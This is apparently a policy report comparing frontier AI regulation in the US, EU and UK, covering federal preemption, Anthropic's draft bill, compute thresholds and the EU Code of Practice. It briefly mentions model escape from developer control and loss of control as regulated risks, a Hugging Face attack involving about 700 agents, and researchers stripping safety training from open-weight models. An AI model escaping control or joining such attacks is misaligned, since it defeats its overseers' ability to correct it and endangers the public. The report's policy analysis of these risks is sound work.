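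Butler's claim about the president is well supported. The December order relies on lawsuits and funding conditions, which would be unnecessary if Trump could cancel a state law by signing a document. The courts have not settled the rest of the argument. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the Colorado act, but the state replaced it with a weaker law in May 2026 before any judge ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). As of late November, neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had produced a ruling. The threat of litigation and lost funding may still discourage legislators, as the White House's letter apparently did in Utah.

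### Voluntary measures and the White House Accord

Mythos made the administration more interested in safety. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said in the spring of 2026 that the administration was considering an order under which models with major security implications would be "proven safe" before release. The order that followed in June only created a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access to their models, CSIS reports.

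That same month the government showed it could still act forcefully without a safety statute. On 12 June it used export-control law to bar non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic halted access to both and restored it on 1 July, a day after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, so they are a crude way to make a model safer for Americans.

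On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the federal government, did not sign. The Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

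The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". If a signatory dismisses its auditor, the Accord gives the government no power to fine the company or stop its next release. By contrast, a large developer in California that ignores its own published safety framework breaks the law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the Accord but pointed out that the public would be at risk if even one company broke its promises.

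### The bills in Congress

The most developed federal proposal began as a draft called the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it on 4 June 2026. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and give independent inspectors full access to their records, staff and systems. Penalties would have been up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department, would have had $300 million over three years to oversee the scheme.

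In return, the draft would have frozen state laws specifically about AI model development for three years. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a think tank, thought the draft's safety rules were the best yet proposed at federal level. But in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) he judged the draft harmful overall because it would preempt state law so broadly. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the *Washington Examiner*'s *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

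The sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would cover developers of models trained above 10^26 FLOP, with duties that depend on the developer's size, and it would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Its preemption clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still legislate on other matters, including child protection and the conduct of businesses that use AI.

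Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a separate bill on catastrophic risk when disagreements with Anthropic put their agreement on hold, according to sources of the news service Punchbowl cited in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic reportedly wanted public disclosure of risks and objected to giving Commerce an ongoing power to block models. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the far stricter Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress had passed comprehensive rules.

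### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Anthropic was circulating its own bill among members of Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on the 16th. The draft grew out of a framework Anthropic released in June. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

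Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers would test their models for severe risks and publish safety plans and reports on new models. They would protect whistleblowers and report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with Commerce would regularly review each company and its models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to tell the department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

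Commerce could not then stop the model itself. It would have to petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and show that:

- the risk was foreseeable and imminent;
- it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people; and
- it came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

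These numbers come from California law, which uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a developer must assess and plan for. Anthropic's draft instead uses them to set the level of danger below which the government could not intervene. If government testers found that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, fifty deaths would be easy to imagine. But the developer could argue that no attack was imminent because nobody was known to be planning one. Commerce might have to wait for evidence of a plot, and by then someone could already have the instructions.

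Anthropic's draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. This would nullify the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 but leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in force. Hashim finds the FRONTIER Act's preemption broadly similar, but Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that a court order against a dangerous model would probably be harder to obtain under the draft than under existing law.

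Anthropic's draft would also let developers choose and pay their evaluators, provided that the payment did not depend on the findings, and evaluators could certify themselves. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The FRONTIER Act would instead set standards for evaluators. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set such standards, even if the early audits proved worthless, and neither could the states.

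There is a reasonable case for involving a judge. The administration had banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February and forced it to suspend its best models in June, so the company had reason to fear officials who could shut off a model without a judge's approval. But the judge's review could come after the order takes effect. Congress could let officials suspend a model briefly in an emergency and require a judge to review the suspension within days, which would limit the damage from both an unjustified order and a dangerous model.

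Bullock had also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than rival companies had offered, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that its lower threshold for frontier models could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. Two days after the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. He also said the company would reconsider the risk thresholds and propose ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors, according to the Russian report *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

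On 30 November Amodei published an essay that departed from the draft on several of these points. He now wanted government agencies or licensed outsiders to test models, and he wanted the authorities to be able to block training as well as deployment if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, and federal law would leave states "largely free to adopt stronger protections". Bullock liked the essay but doubted that Anthropic would lobby for it. In a post reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he said that the only federal bill the company had backed did none of the sensible things Amodei described.

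### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November 2026. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new Congress meets in January. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

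Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. On 19 November she released a summary of a version with "floor preemption", under which federal law would set minimum requirements and states could go further. She also wants broader incident reporting, and new disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may proceed without him. She had not published the full text by the end of November.

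Losing Republican support would make a federal bill harder to pass even with these majorities. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the minority's power to block a vote by prolonging debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, which on the November figures would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and argues that strict rules would help China catch up. States face fewer obstacles, and Democrats will hold 30 of the 50 governorships.

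### One standard or many

The technology industry's main argument for a single standard is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue he expected from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends heavily on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

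Matt Schruers, the association's president, told a panel on 1 December that inconsistent rules are hardest on small businesses, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He gave the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it. That difficulty is real but has little to do with frontier models. Only a few states have frontier laws, and California's law places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. These companies can afford to comply with several similar laws, and they can reuse most of the safety framework that is central to each.

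A better argument for federal rules is that the dangers are national. An engineered pathogen would not stop at a state border, and federal agencies have classified intelligence about weapons that a state attorney general lacks. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, told the same panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He is sponsoring a state law on those risks because Congress has not acted. Preemption would make sense once federal duties were at least as strong as the state ones, but the 2025 moratorium included no federal duties to replace them.

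Supporters of state action also value the chance to experiment. The Illinois audits could show whether yearly outside checks find anything useful before Congress imposes them on the whole country. States can also respond sooner to new risks. Fiefia said of a three-year freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". However, developers do not train a separate model for each state. If one state required a change to the model itself, the whole country would probably get the changed model, including people who had no vote on the law. This objection is weaker for the laws enacted so far, which mostly require documents, reports and audits.

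A federal floor would meet many of the concerns on both sides, though it would not give the industry the uniform rules it wants. Butler supports a version in which Congress adopts the strongest state protections and courts resolve any direct conflicts. Someone would still have to decide which state laws are "more protective". If a state required incident reports within a day but covered fewer incidents than federal law, its rule would be stronger in one respect and weaker in the other. Unless Congress required each duty to be compared separately, companies could spend years in court arguing that federal law overrides the whole state law.

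## Which models and developers are covered?

EU law covers many more models than any American state law. It puts basic duties on the providers of most large general-purpose models and adds heavier duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The California and New York laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times that threshold, and apply their main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The UK has no threshold in law, only Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules for "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models.

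### General-purpose models in the EU

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act set strict rules for recruitment tools and none for spam filters, regardless of the underlying model. According to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026), the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, warned in August 2021 that the proposal did not address models that serve many uses at once. Negotiators added rules for the models themselves and agreed on them in December 2023.

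The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many different products. Companies would struggle to apply that definition on their own, so in July 2025 the European Commission offered a simpler test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under this test, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

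The Commission's draft proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of the small models it had used as reference points were unrepresentative, because academics and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

The compute threshold is only a guide. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech exceeds it but is not general-purpose, because it performs only one task. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks well. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

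### Systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP

The heavier duties legally depend on a model's capabilities. A general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training the model took more than 10^25 FLOP. The 2026 amendments did not change that threshold, as the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows.

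The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing capacity well before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the run begins. The two weeks can therefore start before the model exists. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it.

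The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so a company that estimates 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP could end up using 1.1 × 10^25. The company must keep tracking the total, which could cross the threshold during training or later updates.

A provider can argue in its notification that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, but it must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission's view is that the risks of a model with good safeguards still need managing. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument and stop only if it agrees.

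This procedure could become more important as models improve. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, but the 10^25 FLOP threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 was the leading model of early 2023, so its developer could hardly have argued that it was behind the frontier, but a company using that much compute to train a model in December 2026 might have a good argument.

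### Designation below the line

The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises it. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission adds in its guidance on AI agents that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

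A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model when required, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secret protection.

Designation would only partly address Newsom's complaint about small, specialised models, because it applies only to general-purpose ones. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as an input type that could matter, but a specialised model that only designed proteins would probably fall outside these rules even if it could help design a toxin. Biden's revoked executive order instead set a much lower reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

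### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many businesses fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a business becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, that happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as a high threshold that most fine-tuning will not reach.

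For an original model of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the cutoff is a third of that, or 1.2 × 10^25. A business that neither knows nor can estimate the original figure must instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10^24. A business without this information can therefore face a stricter test, so it has a good reason to ask the developer for the figure.

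A business whose changes to a model exceed the threshold only has to document those changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model had systemic risk, the business must also notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified version.

The one-third rule can miss small modifications that are dangerous. Researchers have repeatedly removed the safety training from open-weight models with a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission could still argue that such a change significantly altered the systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only indicative. But a business that read the guidelines would reasonably assume that making the change did not make it a provider.

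The rules also cover models that reach the EU indirectly. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into an app and launches the app in France. The American developer is the model's provider under EU law unless it clearly excluded use in the EU. If it did, the Canadian company becomes the provider.

### The American tests

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training by the developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers have some duties under the statute, and large ones have more. CSIS instead treats the compute and revenue conditions as a single test for coverage.

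The revenue does not have to come from AI, so a supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would immediately be a large frontier developer. Investment does not count as revenue, so a heavily funded start-up with no product would stay in the lower level. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by a former chief scientist of OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without releasing a product.

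An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost of at least $100 million. It also covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, if their compute cost at least $5 million. The final text, as amended in 2026, dropped both cost tests and adopted California's combination of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. CSIS describes Illinois SB 315 as similar in structure to these laws, although it also places duties on outside evaluators. CSIS gives no separate thresholds for SB 315.

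None of these states copied the EU's one-third rule. In California, a developer must itself use more than 10^26 operations to count as a frontier developer, so a business that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not qualify unless its own training is that large.

### A worked example

A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, by the rule of thumb of 6 × parameters × training tokens. This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a third of California's threshold. Meta's Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, took a similar amount, about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR cited in Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

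A developer can check the figure against its hardware records. The Commission's guidelines give the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is the running time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice. With 16,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and 40% utilisation, the example model would take about 66 days to train.

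The rule of thumb works for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, but many recent models use only a fraction of them at a time. V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the right estimate, based on the 37 billion, is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put V3 far above the threshold.

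The 400-billion-parameter model falls below California's compute threshold, whatever its developer's revenue. Revenue can matter for a larger model, such as one with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how the rules apply to three invented developers that release these models.

| Developer and annual revenue | EU, either model | California, 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | California, 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
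|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, $20 million | Systemic-risk duties | Outside the law | Frontier developer |
| University, $2 billion | Systemic-risk duties if it places the model on the market | Outside the law | Large frontier developer, if its income counts as gross revenue |
| Large company, $50 billion | Systemic-risk duties | Outside the law | Large frontier developer |

The start-up benefits most from the American approach. California gives it lighter duties than the large company even if their models are identical, whereas the EU gives both the same systemic-risk duties. The lighter duties make sense if the aim is to spare small firms compliance costs, but they are harder to defend as a safety measure because having few customers doesn't make a developer's model less dangerous.

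A revenue threshold may not protect a large American research university, which can take in billions of dollars a year from fees, grants and hospitals. New York's legislature addressed this in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 by exempting accredited universities engaged in academic research. The EU's AI Act excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. A university that publishes a model for anyone to use may lose that protection, because supplying a model free of charge can still be a commercial activity. For now, the cost of compute matters more than any of these rules, because training the larger model would occupy the same 16,000 chips for about seven months, which few universities could afford.

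### Open-weight models

EU law exempts providers of qualifying open-source models from preparing technical documentation for the authorities, writing documentation for businesses that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative if they are based outside the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about the data used to train it.

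Many models that people call open do not qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. The Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate licence above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licence does for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Developers may still include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

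The exemption ends when a model has systemic risk, so the 400-billion-parameter model would not benefit from an open licence. This is sensible because nobody can recall the downloaded copies if the model proves dangerous. A smaller open-weight model could be harder to designate because people can download it without registering, so the Commission may not know whether it has 10,000 business users.

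California does not exempt open-weight models, so a Chinese or American developer that publishes its parameters faces the same thresholds as one that keeps them secret.

### How many models exceed each line

According to CSIS, Epoch AI's database in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It listed around 15 more between 10^25 and 10^26. On these figures, about 18 models exceeded the EU threshold, and only two companies had a model above the American one.

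These counts are almost certainly too low. Most leading developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch has to estimate it from clues such as hardware and training time, and for some models the clues are poor. In June 2025 Epoch had already listed more than 30 models it believed were above 10^25 FLOP. The lower count in 2026 probably reflects a stricter standard of evidence, since the compute used to train an existing model can't decrease.

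Companies' behaviour also suggests that California's law covers more developers than xAI and OpenAI. Anthropic published a compliance framework under SB 53 in December 2025, although CSIS's list of models above 10^26 FLOP includes none of Anthropic's. A developer knows how much compute it used, but outsiders may be unable to prove that the law covers it. This is a practical problem for state officials because California has no equivalent of the EU rule that developers must notify regulators of a model because of its compute.

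### What training compute misses

The Act uses compute as one rough indicator of capability, and the Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy". Its main advantage is that it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. For several years that number was a fairly good guide to capability, because developers improved their models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. They now have other methods, each of which affects the compute count differently.

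In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as maths problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The simple formula leaves this stage out. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 5 trillion tokens of attempts. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6, so this stage adds

(2 + 6) × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

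The total compute rises to 5.2 × 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission expects developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, so reinforcement learning can push a model over the threshold after its main training run. Developers can exclude some related compute, such as that used to train the reward models that score the model's attempts.

Inference means running a finished model. A developer can often get better answers by letting a model work on a problem for longer or by running many copies together. This does not add to training compute unless the developer uses the results to train a model. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, but the training compute of the underlying models would have been the same with only one agent.

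Distillation creates a larger gap. Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, 2 trillion of which were generated by the 400-billion-parameter model. Training the smaller model takes 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating the 2 trillion tokens takes another 1.6 × 10^24. The developer must count the compute used for generation if the data is not public, including compute spent on discarded drafts. The total is 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model do not count, although the smaller model has inherited some of its abilities.

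DeepSeek's R1 made legislators worry about cheap models in January 2025. DeepSeek made R1 mainly by applying reinforcement learning to V3, then used R1 to produce smaller distilled models, although CSIS calls R1 itself a distilled model. A law aimed at distillation could therefore have missed R1. CSIS suggests that New York dropped its distillation clause because other techniques might also produce small, powerful models.

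Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. A strict compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5, the more capable model.

This evidence makes compute a poor final test of danger, but it can still be a useful first filter. In 2024, AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for using compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, and then using capability tests to decide how much regulation they need. The EU's system is closest to this, because a provider can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate models trained with less compute. SB 53 has no such procedure, so a California developer has frontier duties only if it exceeds 10^26 FLOP, regardless of how capable its model is.

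Thresholds also need updating. The Commission must adjust the EU's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. California's technology department must review the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to propose a law if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped that provision too.

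### Capability, reach or the developer

A threshold based on capability would apply to any model that could, for example, help a novice make a pathogen. It matches the purpose of these laws better than a compute threshold does. But somebody has to test every plausible model, usually late in its training, to find out which ones qualify, and tests can underestimate a model if the testers don't give it the right tools or enough time. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to add benchmarks to the compute threshold. Until it does, the Commission reads the Act as making a provider's duty to notify depend on compute.

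Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) examine a different criterion, how widely people use a model, in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Commission's research centre. Reach is relevant to risks such as manipulation, where a small flaw can do great damage if millions of people rely on the same model. It is less relevant to weapons or loss of control. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of its capabilities, so a test based only on the number of users would have missed it.

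Other proposals would regulate companies instead of individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that the law should cover companies that spend very large amounts on AI research, perhaps $1 billion a year. Such a company would be responsible for everything it develops, including small models, models it never releases and the agents it runs internally. Anthropic's June framework used the same spending figure as one of its alternative tests.

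Spending is a better measure than revenue for deciding which developers to cover. A spending threshold would include a start-up with billions in investment and no sales, but not a supermarket chain that trained one modest model. Michigan's bill covers models that cost more than $5 million in compute if their developer spent over $100 million on training in the previous year. These figures seem designed for a developer like DeepSeek, whose final training run was reportedly cheap but followed many expensive experiments.

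A test based only on spending would miss a dangerous model that a small company made by distillation or by a much more efficient method. This is a reason to keep a power to designate individual models as well.

### Labour's "handful of companies"

The European Commission has used a phrase similar to Labour's. In December 2024 its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) stated that "a handful of companies" were then developing models with systemic risk, and added that this could change. The number has probably grown since. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, to its questions about safety and security. The Commission has not named them, and some may not have a model above 10^25 FLOP, but with more than 30 responding, a British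 law with the EU's threshold seems likely to cover more than a handful.

California's test is closer to what Labour promised. A similar UK test would most likely cover Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and perhaps a few other large American and Chinese companies. The UK would need to count affiliates' revenue as California does, because Google DeepMind, the leading developer based in London, belongs to a much larger American group.

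Ministers could also let a regulator choose the companies. Britain already does this in digital markets, where the competition authority can impose special rules on a firm if an investigation finds that it has "strategic market status". Only firms with more than £25 billion in global turnover or £1 billion in UK turnover can be designated. A similar system for AI would keep the list short and let the regulator add a smaller developer if Parliament set the financial threshold low enough, but each designation would take time and the company could challenge it in court. The AI clause in the cyber security bill does not settle which developers to cover, because it depends on an incident involving an AI agent and sets no threshold for the developer.

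## What must developers do, and from what point?

The EU sets out a process for developers of frontier models to find and reduce risks, and much of it starts when training does. California, New York and Illinois mainly require large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. Britain has only voluntary commitments from developers. California's law is clearer than the EU's in covering models that a company uses internally but never releases.

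### The AI Act's own duties

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* lists:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, including the results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- tell businesses that build on the model enough for them to understand what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect owners who reserve their works from data mining; and
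- publish a summary of the training data, using the AI Office's template.

A provider could comply with Article 53 of the EU AI Act and still release a dangerous model. The article requires it to document its tests, but not to look for particular dangers or act on what it finds.

Article 55, the European Union's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, adds four duties. A provider must evaluate its model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and report serious incidents.

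Article 55 does not specify which dangers developers must test for or what level of risk is unacceptable. The Code of Practice supplies most of this detail.

### How the Code's risk process works

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* deals with Article 53 in its chapters on transparency and copyright. Its Safety and Security chapter deals with Article 55, so it matters only for models with systemic risk. That chapter centres on a safety framework that each company writes for itself (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

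The framework must set out risk tiers, which are mainly levels of dangerous capability, and the safeguards the company will need at each one. The company must also estimate when its models will first reach a higher tier. It must explain who is responsible for managing the risks, and whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed. It reviews the framework at least once a year, or sooner if, for example, an incident or near miss suggests the framework isn't working.

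Every signatory to the Code must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. It then writes scenarios for each risk, such as a novice following the model's advice in a laboratory to try to make a pathogen.

Next, the company gathers evidence that doesn't depend on its own model, such as published research and the abilities of rival models. Its evaluators test the model, perhaps by comparing novices who can use it with novices who have only a search engine. The company uses the results to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it could be. A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, published a template framework based on the Code with separate standards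 for the evaluators' qualifications, their resources and the rigour of their work.

The company then compares its estimate with its criteria and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before going further. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, lists filtering the training data and giving people access in stages as examples. For the pathogen risk, a company might remove some virology papers from the data or limit certain answers to vetted researchers. Commitment 4 of the Code, published by the European Commission, covers decisions to continue developing or using a model as well as to release it, so an unacceptable result could interrupt training.

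Safeguards on a model's answers are of little use if a thief can copy the weights and remove the safeguards. The Code therefore requires each company to set a security goal that identifies the kinds of attacker it intends to withstand, and to choose protections to meet it. ALLAI notes that these protections include measures against insiders.

The company must normally give the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. The report explains the company's tests, its safeguards and why it considers the risks acceptable. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the model before release. The company must also send the AI Office its full, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. The public might not see either document. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies have to publish summaries only when necessary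 to reduce the risks.

The acceptance criteria are the weakest part of this process because each company writes its own. A company with a lenient biological risk tier could release a model that a more cautious rival would hold back. Each company must justify its criteria to the AI Office and keep its framework at least up to the state of the art, which gives officials grounds to object. But the Code contains no common limit that officials could apply to every company.

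The process also takes a lot of expert labour. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They cited estimates that the threshold of 10^25 FLOP could cover hundreds of models within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or find other ways to limit the duties to the most advanced models. The chapter allows smaller companies to use simpler methods, which may include exemptions from some reporting.

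### Who signed, and what the others must show

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, in the words of Samwald and colleagues, so a signatory could follow it and still breach the Act. The Commission intends to focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and it may reduce a fine for a company that has done so.

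The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters. They include most of the leading American developers, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral AI. Many of the others are small European companies that probably have no model with systemic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies go through the safety process.

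xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported at the end of July 2025. The company objected to the copyright chapter as overreach. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

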